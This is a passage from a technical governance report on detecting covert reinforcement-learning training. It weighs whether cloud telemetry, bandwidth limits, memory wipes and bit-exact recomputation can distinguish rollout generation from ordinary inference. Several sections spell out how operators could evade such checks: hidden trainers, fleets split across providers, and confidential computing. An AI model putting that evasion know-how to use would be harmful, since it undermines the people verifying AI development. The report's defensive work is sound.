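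Much of this pattern can occur without training, as an experiment by Hong and colleagues shows. To test their router, they generated the same mixture of rollouts, including the groups and the agent tasks, with a fixed version of the model and didn't train on the results. In the full training runs, each server emptied its cache after loading new weights and had to process the histories again. An operator could notice all the servers emptying their caches at once without looking at any weights, but this isn't a dependable sign of training, since an example in NVIDIA's guide keeps the cache when the weights change.

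In each of these comparisons, the most dependable sign of rollout generation is that the model keeps changing while it answers requests. To tell rollout generation apart from evaluation of successive model versions, the operator also has to compare the prompts. These comparisons assume that the people sending requests are either training a model or using one.

### Training on customers' own requests

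Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on what users do with the suggestions. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance that the user accepts is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

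0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

So the model maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The expected reward for a suggestion is 0.15 with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 with a 10% chance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and edits elsewhere in the code. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

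Because the training is on-policy, Cursor has to deploy each new version to users and collect data from it before the next training step. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which users make 25 to 33 million requests at the average rate.

Almost all of the request features described above can be absent here. A programmer pauses at one point in a file, and the model makes one suggestion. The scheme doesn't require a group of answers to the same prompt, because the reward comes from the user's reaction and the trainer can average over a huge number of different situations. The requests should also rise and fall with working hours, and the answers are short edits. The traffic is a source of rollouts because Cursor records whether the user accepted the suggestion and passes this to a trainer.

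Composer, the company's larger coding model, works on whole tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor's software records how they respond.
2. The company collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. The trainer computes new values for all the model's weights.
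4. Cursor tests the new version for regressions and, if the results are good, releases it to users.

The post mentions two measures of success. The rate at which the agent's edits stay in the code rose by 2.28% in a live comparison, and the rate at which users send a dissatisfied follow-up message fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues also say most interactions are short enough for Composer to receive feedback within an hour. They expect longer tasks to make feedback less frequent but clearer.

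Composer also learns in simulated coding environments, with rollouts generated at Fireworks. A Composer request in a server log could therefore come from a customer whose session Cursor won't use for training, a customer whose session will train the next version, or a simulated task with no customer. Even someone who read the text closely might not be able to tell which, because Cursor tries to make the simulations as faithful to real use as possible.

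Frequent new weights aren't conclusive either. If each cycle starts as soon as the last one ends, Tab receives 12 to 16 versions a day and Composer about five. That would be good evidence of training, but an overseer who expected new weights every few minutes, as with dedicated workers, would probably classify both models as ordinary serving. And when every server receives the new version, the update doesn't show which of their requests contributed to it.

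Under the simplified Tab scheme, whether a request will contribute to training can't be determined, even in principle, when the server produces the answer, because it may depend on what happens afterwards on the customer's laptop. A suggestion counts for or against the model depending on whether the user accepts it. When the model shows no suggestion, the reward is zero and, in the basic form of the algorithm, the request adds nothing to the update.

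A company probably has to decide within hours or days whether to train on customer conversations, because this kind of reinforcement learning needs fresh rollouts. Stored conversations stay usable much longer for other types of training, such as fine-tuning on good examples.

### Rollouts on shared inference services

Rollout generation and ordinary inference can share servers even when customers' requests aren't used as rollouts. Weights & Biases (W&B), which makes tools for machine-learning developers, sells reinforcement learning as a service. The customer supplies the tasks and a way to score them. According to W&B's *Introducing Serverless RL*, the service sends rollout requests to W&B Inference, its commercial inference product, and training steps to a separate GPU cluster. Between training steps, it replaces the customer's LoRA adapter on W&B Inference with the newly trained one.

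According to W&B's *Serverless RL* documentation, every version a customer trains is automatically hosted there, ready for testing or production, so the customer can keep using the same product after training ends. A request made during training and one made afterward can go to the same service, use the same adapter and produce the same answer. Only the first is a rollout, because the training program collects the answer and its score. W&B wants to narrow the gap between training and serving further, and describes continuous learning from experience as its ultimate aim.

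The underlying hardware is shared too. W&B says it spreads its infrastructure across many users' jobs, and CoreWeave, whose cloud hosts the service, says rollouts run on a shared cluster and customers pay by the token. Neither company says whether one GPU handles rollouts and production requests at the same time. During the public preview, W&B doesn't charge for training the adapter, so the invoice for a training run would list only inference and storage. The service scales to dozens of GPUs, far fewer than a leading developer uses, though many customers could be training at once.

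Fireworks offers a similar arrangement for larger customers who keep their own trainer, so Fireworks, unlike W&B, need not run one. Rollouts run on capacity that the customer reserves, and Fireworks advertises that customers can share it between rollouts, production inference and training. The same GPUs might therefore generate rollouts in the morning and serve users in the afternoon.

Sharing could become much more fine-grained. Shi and colleagues studied a week of traffic on 1,100 Ant Group GPUs serving rarely used models, to see how often the GPUs could be lent to less urgent work such as rollouts or batch jobs. If a model gave up its GPUs after a minute without requests, about 38% of all GPU time would be available. Each GPU would return to its original customers about 99 times a day, and half of the loans would last about a minute or less. These figures are upper limits from a replay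 of past traffic, and the company has not yet tested the rollout part of the system as a whole. Gao and colleagues have gone further with rollouts, building a system that decides at each turn whether to use a dedicated GPU or a borrowed one. A single rollout can therefore leave requests in the logs of both a training cluster and a commercial one.

The question of whether such a machine is a rollout worker has no stable answer. An overseer could ask what share of its work went into training, and the service's internal labels would often show this. W&B, for instance, has to know which requests belong to a training job to send the results to the right trainer. GPU readings of power, memory or traffic do not include that label.

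With products like Tab, the label may not even exist when the server does the work. Suppose two companies offer the same coding assistant to similar customers, and both record which suggestions users accept. One uses the records for a weekly sales report, and the other feeds them to a trainer. Until the second company installs its next version, the servers receive the same kinds of requests and perform the same computation, so no measurement of the servers could show which company is training. The evidence would have to come from where the records go after they leave the server, or from the trainer that reads them.

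## What a cloud provider knows about its customers' workloads

A company that rents out the servers, the storage and the trainer's machines may be able to follow records after they leave a server, and it knows who pays for each machine. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made the first full argument that cloud providers could use data they already hold to recognise large training runs, and could verify customers' accounts of what they are doing on behalf of regulators.

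They focused mainly on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. They placed reinforcement learning in a later stage, called enhancement, which they expected to be smaller. They thought providers could probably recognise large-scale pretraining and large-scale inference, but did not consider a training run that looks like inference on most of its machines.

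### The data providers already hold

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. They sorted the available data into five categories:

- **Customer information**, such as names, payment details, internet addresses and login times. Customers can falsify much of this.
- **Billing records**, which show the hardware a customer requested and the hours it used. Customers can hardly alter these.
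- **Cluster readings**, such as power consumption and traffic between servers.
- **Server readings**, such as how busy the chips and their memory are. Some providers collect these.
- **The workload itself**, meaning the code, data and settings. Providers normally don't inspect it.

The simplest check uses only billing records. A customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network probably intends to train a large model, and the length of the rental shows whether the customer had enough computing power to do so. A provider could check more precisely by setting thresholds for the technical readings or training a classifier on them. The table compares a scattered rollout fleet with the features that Heim and colleagues expected training to have.

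| Expected feature of large-scale training | Scattered rollout fleet |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of chips rented together | Groups of any size, in any place |
| Fast network between servers | Unnecessary if each copy of the model fits on one server |
| Fairly constant, high chip utilisation | Steady load in asynchronous runs, waves in synchronous ones |
| Regular exchanges between servers as they train in parallel | No gradient exchange among workers |
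| Little traffic with outside networks | Regular downloads of weights and uploads of rollouts |
| Weights that change in memory | Present, each time a new policy arrives |

Only the last feature clearly applies to rollout workers, and providers can't yet monitor it. Heim and colleagues listed this kind of monitoring as not currently possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as medium and estimates that it is less than three years away. The monitor would have to allow for long gaps between weight changes, since a rollout worker's weights may change every few minutes rather than at every training step. It would also flag a commercial server that swaps models or adapters.

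Providers already meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. Heim and colleagues point out that the volume and timing of these transfers could show whether machines outside the cluster took part in a training run. For identifying a rollout fleet, these records are probably more useful than the number of chips or the speed of the network.

### Tests and rules since 2024

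The early evidence for workload classification came from research computers. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using more than 3,000 workloads. They warn that real customers' workloads vary more, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described resistance to deliberate evasion as untested. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari published tests of disguised training, with cloud providers among the intended users. Their results support the proposal for training that runs on monitored chips, but not for rollout workers.

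Heim and colleagues used US Executive Order 14110 as their case study because it began to give cloud providers a role in identifying foreign customers and reporting their largest training runs. The government rescinded the order in January 2025.

### What each type of rental lets the provider read

A provider's view of a GPU depends heavily on who controls the driver, the software through which programs use the chip.

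| What the customer rents | Who controls the driver | What the provider can usually observe |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on a managed platform | Provider | Detailed chip counters, power and traffic |
| Virtual machine with whole GPUs | Customer | Maintenance readings, power and traffic |
| Bare machine | Customer | Maintenance readings, power and traffic |
| Confidential virtual machine | Customer | Basic card health, power and traffic |
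| Managed inference | Provider | All of the above, plus prompts, answers and model versions |

NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* lists the counters that its Run:ai platform can display for containerized workloads, including core activity, memory traffic and use of the matrix-multiplication units. According to NVIDIA's help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, reading these counters normally requires administrator rights, and a container (a packaged program that shares its host's operating system) needs permission from the host. A provider that runs the host can therefore read the counters even if it denies them to the customer.

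A virtual machine has its own operating system, which a program called a hypervisor separates from the host. Providers often assign whole GPUs to one virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that only the driver inside that virtual machine can then access the GPU. This is a problem for Rahman and Tajdari's detector because they assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the host, but the driver that supplies their nine counters runs inside the customer's virtual machine. The provider would have to find another source of data or ask the customer to run a monitoring program, whose readings the customer might be able to falsify.

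One such source is the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that technicians use for remote maintenance. Nertney and Mandakolathur list temperature and performance counters among the GPU information it can normally provide. Rahman and Tajdari's error rates may not apply to a detector that used these readings, because the readings may differ from their nine counters in what they measure and how often.

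On a bare-metal server, the customer runs all the software, though the provider still controls the network. Heim and colleagues rate utilisation and profiling counters as difficult to collect on such servers.

With managed inference, by contrast, the provider runs the model itself. Heim and colleagues' 2024 definition of a compute provider excludes companies that offer only ready-made models. That made sense for detecting pretraining, which can't happen through such a service. But Fireworks and W&B now run customers' rollouts on inference services, so a rule based on that definition could leave out the companies best able to observe rollout generation.

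### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is designed to keep the provider from seeing a customer's workload. The processor isolates the customer's virtual machine, and the GPU encrypts data that passes between itself and that machine, so the provider can't read the customer's prompts or weights. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU also disables its performance counters in this mode, because someone could use them to infer what it is doing. The management controller can read only anonymous information about the card's health.

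The provider still controls the network and the electricity supply, so it can measure traffic and power. The host may also be able to count large transfers to the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how encrypted data passes through a staging buffer outside the protected memory. A full copy of new weights would presumably appear there as a large burst, even though the host couldn't read it.

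Customers have ordinary reasons to choose this mode, such as protecting medical records or a valuable model. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that it reduced inference throughput by only 1.0–7.5% in tests on servers with NVIDIA B300 chips. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found H100s in production with this mode only at Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. NVIDIA's newer servers support it across eight chips and encrypt the links between them.

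In 2025, confidential computing suited rollout generation better than large-scale training. NVIDIA's release notes from August of that year listed GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing (NVIDIA, 2025). GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, and large training clusters rely on it to exchange gradients quickly. Rollout workers on separate servers exchange no gradients, so they lose much less without it. Later software may have removed the restriction.

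The same hardware could eventually help an overseer. Before a confidential workload starts, the GPU produces a signed report, called an attestation, which shows that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not whether it will generate rollouts. Heim and colleagues suggest extending attestation so that customers could prove selected facts about a workload without revealing the rest. For a server suspected of generating rollouts, it would be useful to prove that its weights had not changed for a month. That would rule out a policy in training, though a provider would still need another explanation for a service whose weights do change.

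### When nobody sees the whole fleet

Researchers use the term compute structuring for dividing a workload among accounts or companies to stay below a regulatory limit, by analogy with splitting bank deposits. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method for detecting it. They support it with argument rather than experiments. It works as follows:

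1. The provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the workload is. If the customer declares training, the provider accepts that.
2. Otherwise, the provider compares the total number of operations, the operations per second and the bandwidth between servers with three thresholds. A workload above all three counts as training. A workload above one or two counts as potentially training.
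3. The provider adds up workloads in these two groups if they ran one after another, or if they ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total exceeds a limit, someone inspects them.

For a reporting limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 in the second step. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second. Their capacity is

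1,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 million seconds = 2.6 × 10^24 operations

A rollout fleet of this size would count as potentially training, but so would a chat service on the same hardware. Seferis and Fist accept extra false alarms because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. That reason is weaker here because many more companies buy inference.

The method's third step could link a rollout worker to its trainer even when the updates are compressed. Seferis and Fist set the limit on exchanged data by multiplying the model's size by the expected number of updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. For a 64 GB model and 1,000 updates, the product is 64 TB, and dividing it by 1,000 gives a limit of 64 GB. A worker that receives 1,000 sparse updates of 1.9 GB each gets 1.9 TB in total, about 30 times the limit.

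It could do so only if someone measured the traffic between them and both had passed the second step. If the weights pass through storage or a relay, linking them also requires that service's records. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if separate sites can train with almost no data exchange. Rollout generation requires more exchange than that, but it can involve many more sites than they had in mind.

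They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would have to split a next-generation run across more than ten large providers to keep each part below a suitable threshold. Both arguments depend on large, fast clusters being scarce, but rollout workers don't need such clusters. Some of the computers in INTELLECT-2 belonged to volunteers, and no cloud provider keeps records about a volunteer's own computer. If a developer has its own data centre, no independent company holds the records. For that case, Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

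To reconstruct a fleet spread over several providers, an overseer would need at least these records from each:

- the person or company that ultimately controls each account, under an identifier that all providers share
- the chips rented and the times of use
- the time, size and endpoints of large recurring transfers, including access to storage
- the customer's declared purpose

Identity records help only if the identities are genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that apparently unrelated cloud customers may all be working for one actor. Transfer records don't depend on names. If one provider recorded an upload every six minutes and twenty others recorded downloads of the same size shortly afterwards, an overseer would have good reason to investigate, even if every account had a different owner. But a company distributing frequent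 data updates could produce the same pattern.

Sharing these records would be difficult. Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names with identifiers and reporting only workloads above a certain size. The size limit protects small customers but could remove most of a scattered fleet from the records. Heim and colleagues warn that exchanges between competing providers could expose trade secrets and raise antitrust problems. A customer refused by one provider can divide its work among others or go abroad, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, so providers in different countries would also need compatible rules.

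### How often a flag would be right

Suppose someone built a rollout detector as accurate as the best published detector of training. It would catch 98.9% of rollout workloads and wrongly flag 3.06% of the others, the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured with chip counters. The share of its flags that were correct would be

r × d / [ r × d + (1 − r) × f ]

where r is the share of workloads that are rollouts, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate.

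If 1% of 10,000 inference-like workloads are rollouts, the detector correctly flags about 99 of the 100 rollouts and wrongly flags about 303 of the 9,900 other workloads, so only 25% of its flags are right. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4% of the flags were right, largely because training made up 62% of the runs. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but a far larger share of a provider's workloads would not be rollouts.

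The next table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. The hypothetical second signal catches 90% of rollouts and wrongly flags 5% of other workloads. The provider acts only when both signals agree.

| Situation, per 10,000 workloads | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% are rollouts, one detector | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10% are rollouts, one detector | 989 | 275 | 78% |
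| 1% are rollouts, two independent signals | 89 | 15 | 85% |
| 1% are rollouts, and the second signal repeats half the false flags | 89 | 151 | 37% |
| 90 of the 100 rollout workloads are declared and set aside | 10 | 303 | 3% |

A second signal helps most when it is wrong in different cases from the first. A commercial server that loads new adapters every few minutes could be mistaken for rollout generation in both power readings and network records, because its power draw pauses and it downloads the adapters at regular intervals.

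In the last row, false alarms far outnumber the undeclared rollout workloads because so few remain, but the provider has already learned of 90 others from declarations, without needing a detector. Declarations are therefore most useful for finding honest customers, who might make up nearly all of the cases. For the rest, a declaration gives the provider a specific claim to check and makes a false answer a violation in itself.

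A provider could also question only the customers it flags. Suppose it asked all 402 flagged customers in the first row for evidence, such as the model's release history, and 95% of those flagged wrongly could clear themselves. About 15 false flags would remain alongside the 99 correct ones, so about 87% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes that customers generating rollouts couldn't produce equally convincing evidence. A statement that the workload is inference wouldn't be enough, since both groups could make it.

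Identity checks also help by showing where rollouts are more likely. If 30% of the inference-like workloads run by known model developers were rollouts, 93% of the detector's flags on those workloads would be correct. To get this accuracy, the provider would look less closely at unfamiliar customers, including any that a developer controlled through another company.

Finally, the provider could make the detector stricter. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability, so its user can choose how high that must be to raise a flag. They expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms than a provider worried about its customers. If a stricter detector missed 20% of rollout workloads but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other workloads, 89% of its flags would be right.

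### The privacy objection

Cloud customers expect their provider not to look at their code or data. Heim and colleagues say providers examine it only when they have permission, when maintenance requires it, or when the law compels them. Requiring providers to look for training could weaken this protection, particularly if a foreign government could demand the results.

Rahman and Tajdari reply that their counters reveal only physical effects, not the customer's content. This is a strong reply for their detector, but physical readings can still be used to learn something about a customer's work. They cite research that recovered a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. NVIDIA evidently considers its more detailed profiling counters sensitive too, since it disables them in confidential mode.

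Physical readings alone often can't separate rollout generation from ordinary serving. More informative evidence includes groups of identical prompts, small differences between successive versions of the weights, and scores attached to answers, but finding these usually requires examining the customer's content. Storage records and transfer times reveal less, but they still show whom a customer works with and how often it updates its model.

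Software could examine the content and report only summary statistics, such as the share of prompts that arrived in identical groups or the number of model versions installed in a day. A managed inference service could do this with data it already processes. On a rented machine, the customer would have to allow the software to run, and the overseer would need proof that the software had examined every request. These statistics wouldn't reliably separate rollout generation from ordinary serving for a product like Cursor's Tab, where training depends on records of what users did with the answers.

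## Bandwidth limits and recomputation as alternatives to classification

The checks described so far are meant to identify rollout generation from a chip's power draw, a server's traffic or a customer's prompts. An overseer could instead limit how much data servers can exchange, which would make large-scale training very slow whatever the operator calls it. Or the overseer could have the operator declare what its servers ran, then recompute a random sample of the work to check the declaration. Bandwidth limits work best against pretraining and let most rollout traffic through. Recomputation is more promising because a rollout worker has to keep changing its weights.

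### How a traffic limit slows training

Copies of a model that train together must combine their gradients at every step, while copies that serve users don't need to exchange anything. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates the difference for DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients total 1.34 TB, so a group of chips that sends and receives them every ten seconds moves about 270 GB/s. A rack of 72 GPUs that generates 10,000 tokens a second on each GPU needs only 1.4 MB/s for the text. A limit set between these figures would severely slow training without affecting inference.

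Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this on two servers with two A100 GPUs each. Software on the servers read the network counters every 15 seconds.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2–3 GB/s |
| Training that synchronises only every 500 steps | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | Bursts of up to 700 KB/s |

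They concluded that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would prevent the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. They also set an alarm for any server that moved more than 2 GB in an hour. Synchronising less often cut the total traffic of a training run from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the run still triggered the alarm.

This was a small test, and the software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could have falsified the readings. Loading a model also exceeded the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest either allowing rare bursts or sending weights through a server the overseer trusts, which would check that the model is approved before passing it on. The second option would greatly affect rollouts, because every new version of the policy would have to pass the same check.

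*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the company Lucid Computing, proposes a stricter arrangement that the company has not yet built. The operator would divide its data centre into pods, each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. A device on each pod's outside connection would limit traffic to 125 MB/s in each direction, and a router would send every request to a randomly chosen pod. Random routing is meant to stop the operator from spreading one large model over many pods, since a pod holding one part of the model couldn't reliably reach the pod holding the next.

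Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many GPUs under these restrictions. The estimate, which an AI research tool produced, applies only to pretraining models too large for one pod. The company says its claims do not cover reinforcement learning within a single pod, which it leaves to a later phase based on recomputation.

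Random routing would do little to hinder rollout generation, because rollout workers are interchangeable and any of them can handle a given prompt.

### Delivery times for new weights

Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that their limits may not work against reinforcement learning or LoRA training. The delivery times for new weights in the table show why. The first two rows use the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and the others use deliveries measured in the PULSE and adapter experiments.

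| Delivery | At 10 MB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 100 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy, 64 GB | 1.8 hours | 18 hours | 7.4 days |
| Sparse update, 1.9 GB | 3.2 minutes | 32 minutes | 5.3 hours |
| Whole adapter, 139.5 MB | 14 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 23 minutes |
| PULSE update for a 7-billion-parameter model, 108 MB | 11 seconds | 1.8 minutes | 18 minutes |

At 10 MB/s, a worker could easily receive a sparse update every ten minutes, so the limit would hinder only a system that sends full copies. Lucid Computing's limit is looser still, and would allow a full copy to arrive in under nine minutes.

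A limit of 1 MB/s would slow the larger model's updates to one every half hour, and staying under the 2 GB hourly alarm would slow them to one an hour. But PULSE's live run delivered about 1.1 GB an hour to each worker, which is within both limits.

At 100 KB/s, each sparse update takes over five hours. If a run needed 400 versions of the policy, delivering them would take 88 days, compared with less than three days at one version every ten minutes. That delay is serious but doesn't rule out reinforcement learning, since Cursor's Composer already improves in cycles of about five hours. A limit this low would also interfere with ordinary work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a busy rack needs 14 times this bandwidth for text alone, and images need more.

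The rollouts themselves are even harder to stop. The worker in the earlier example returns only 16 KB/s, well under all three limits. Systems that also return a record of the experts chosen for each token would send about 3 MB/s, which exceeds only the two lower limits.

A bandwidth limit therefore doesn't identify rollout workers, and it slows them much less than it slows pretraining. Its effect depends on the size of the updates, which have been getting smaller.

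### A small trainer outside the monitored servers

Even when the limits work as intended, a developer might get around them by training on hidden servers. Suppose an overseer monitors 95% of a developer's computing power and doesn't know about the other 5%. The monitored servers could generate rollouts, which requires little communication, while the unmonitored cluster did the training. Generation often takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, so limiting communication between the monitored servers might hardly slow the run.

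The critic who worked out this objection thinks that, with current algorithms, any one of three measures would probably make such training impractical:

- The overseer accounts for more than 95% of the monitored servers' computation or memory, so that at most 5% is left for undeclared work. The operator would gain little from that, since its hidden cluster could already do as much.
- The operator has to erase the servers' memory every few minutes, before a new version of the policy can finish arriving through a restricted connection.
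- The overseer recomputes outputs accurately enough to leave less than 0.01% of the output unchecked, which is too little to carry useful numbers of rollouts.

At first the critic thought none of these was obviously feasible at short notice. After talking to other researchers, the critic expected prototypes of some of them within months and thought memory accounting and recomputation were the most likely to work.

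Accounting for computation looks difficult because serving hardware is idle much of the time. On the serving GPUs that Gao and colleagues studied, declared requests would account for less than a fifth of the chips' computing capacity, and the overseer would need some other proof that the rest went unused.

Memory is easier to account for because an overseer can check its contents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using network taps to check that most of a cluster's memory contains particular data, such as an approved model's weights or random numbers. The check has to cover almost all of the memory, since a second model might be stored alongside the approved one.

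*Memory Wipes*, an account of tests by the engineering company Amodo Design, describes how the same idea can be used to erase a server's memory. The overseer sends a short key, from which the server calculates enough random-looking numbers to fill its memory. The overseer then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. That is long enough to look up a stored number but too short to calculate it again, so a server that answers correctly must have filled its memory, overwriting whatever was there.

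Amodo Design tested the method on a small Raspberry Pi computer and measured the speed of the main steps on a server with H200 GPUs. Scaled up, the results imply that wiping one tray of a newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, or about 24 hours including its disks. The disks take so long because they slow down as they fill. A 1 TB drive advertised at 4,000 MB/s averaged 160 MiB/s.

These times are too long for wipes "every few minutes". A 43-minute wipe would take up 3% of an operator's serving time if run once a day and 12% if run every six hours. Daily wipes would do little against updates that arrive in half an hour, but they could still be useful alongside a very low bandwidth limit. At 100 KB/s, only about 8.6 GB could arrive in a day, and each wipe would remove the version of the policy that the next sparse update was supposed to modify.

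Moving the disks out of the racks would remove the slowest step. Amodo Design is also investigating partial wipes, which would take less time but leave some of the memory unchecked.

### Replaying a sample of the recorded work

Recomputation checks the servers' output instead of restricting their traffic. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a system for rival countries that don't trust each other's chips. It works as follows:

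1. The operator declares which models, software and hardware it is using. The models have to be on an approved list.
2. Network taps on every connection into and out of a group of servers calculate hashes, a kind of checksum, of the passing data. The overseer receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the overseer picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to computers in an isolated room on the site. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator has failed the check.
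4. The computers run the recorded prompts through the declared model again and compare the results with the recorded answers.
5. They confirm that the model is on the approved list and report only whether the records passed, with the hashes of any that failed.

The hashes are called commitments because they prevent the operator from changing its claims afterwards. At step 3, it can't replace a rollout with a harmless customer conversation, because the conversation would have a different hash.

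Checking a sample is enough because the chance of finding a false record rises quickly with the number of checks. If a share p of the records is false and the overseer checks n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of picking at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the same chance takes 3,000 checks. These numbers don't depend on the size of the data centre. Rollout generation on a useful scale should be easy to find, since if it accounted for 5% of the records, 60 checks would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them.

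The position of the taps determines whether they capture any rollouts. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a tap on a data centre's connection to the outside world. They point out that it wouldn't directly stop undeclared work inside, only prevent the results from leaving. If the trainer is at another site, this tap would capture the rollouts, because they have to leave the data centre and the new weights have to enter it. If the trainer and workers share a building, neither the rollouts nor the weights would pass through the tap.

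Cankaya's working paper allows for a much smaller boundary, around a pod of a few hundred chips. A trainer in another pod would have to exchange weights and rollouts with the workers through tapped connections. If one pod contained both the trainer and the workers, the run could continue undetected until someone used the trained model and its answers failed the replay.

### Weights that have to keep changing

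Recomputation checks whether a particular answer came from a particular set of weights, so the overseer doesn't need to know what a rollout looks like. Kimpson's power monitor also compared a machine's activity with its declared work, but it could check only the kind of activity.

A rollout worker can look like a commercial server in nearly every other respect, but it can't keep the same weights for long, because training works only if they aren't too stale. If its operator declared one fixed model, the declaration would become false at the first update. Declaring every new version would be truthful, but it would give the overseer a list of hundreds of slightly different models, which is good evidence of training. If the rules require approval for each model, running unapproved versions would break them even if the overseer couldn't prove that training had taken place.

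This check would miss two kinds of training-related work. Synthetic data generation with an approved model would pass because the weights never change, even if the answers are later used to train a different model. Products such as Cursor's Tab would also pass if the overseer approved each release. The replay would confirm which version answered a request, but not whether the company later used the customer's reaction for training. So recomputation works well for catching weights that change every few minutes, but not slower forms of learning from a model's output.

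Recomputation also has to be accurate enough to tell one version of a policy from the next. Successive versions differ so little that they will often choose the same next token, so comparing short pieces of text may not distinguish them. A long rollout gives them more opportunities to diverge. Cankaya suggests that operators also record a compact summary of the model's internal activations, which would reveal differences that don't show up in the text.

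Most existing checks accept small numerical differences, because running the same model twice on different equipment rarely gives identical numbers. DiFR, one of the checks Cankaya lists, reads a finished answer in a single prefill pass and can detect that an operator has used a less precise number format. Prototypes of such approximate checks leave about 1% of the output unexplained even on an honest server, a hundred times the 0.01% that the critic's third measure requires. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an approximate check can detect a policy only one or two updates away from the declared model.

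### Reproducing an answer bit for bit

The small differences come mainly from rounding. A chip rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it is processing together.

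Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that this order is almost always reproducible. With unmodified versions of two common inference programs, repeated runs matched exactly when these conditions were the same:

- the GPU model
- the software versions, including the method used for attention
- the number format of the weights
- the way the model was split across chips
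- the batch size

Two A100 cards from different cloud companies gave identical results. The number of other requests in a batch affected the answer, but their contents never did. Of the five conditions, only the batch size changes while a server is running, so the operator would have to record one extra number for each pass through the model.

The exception was a small group of programs for models with weights stored as integers. They let parallel calculations add to the same total in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. Qwen3 8B, one of the models Cankaya tested, gave different results each time with one such program but exactly matching results with another. An overseer could require operators to avoid these programs.

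The overseer doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU. It predicted every bit of the intermediate results in its tests, which included a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model. The program isn't optimised for speed, and checking a much larger model this way could be slow. Another solution is to make the servers' results independent of batch size, but Cankaya cites an implementation that reduced throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek reports very little slowdown with its own version.

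Exact reproduction would remove the margin of error that might let an early version of a policy pass. If the activations or token probabilities differ by even one bit, the declaration is wrong or something has malfunctioned. Rounding would also show which hardware and batch size the operator actually used. An overseer could use the batch sizes to estimate how busy the declared requests had kept the chips, which would help account for their computation.

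Because the check is strict, honest mistakes will also cause mismatches. If an honest operator recorded the wrong batch size once in every 10,000 records, an audit of 3,000 records would have a 26% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Cankaya's working paper therefore calls for tests to establish the usual causes of false alarms, and for a procedure that both sides agree on in advance. A server generating rollouts for much of the day should be easy to tell from one with occasional errors, because a large share of its records would fail.

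### Compartmentalization

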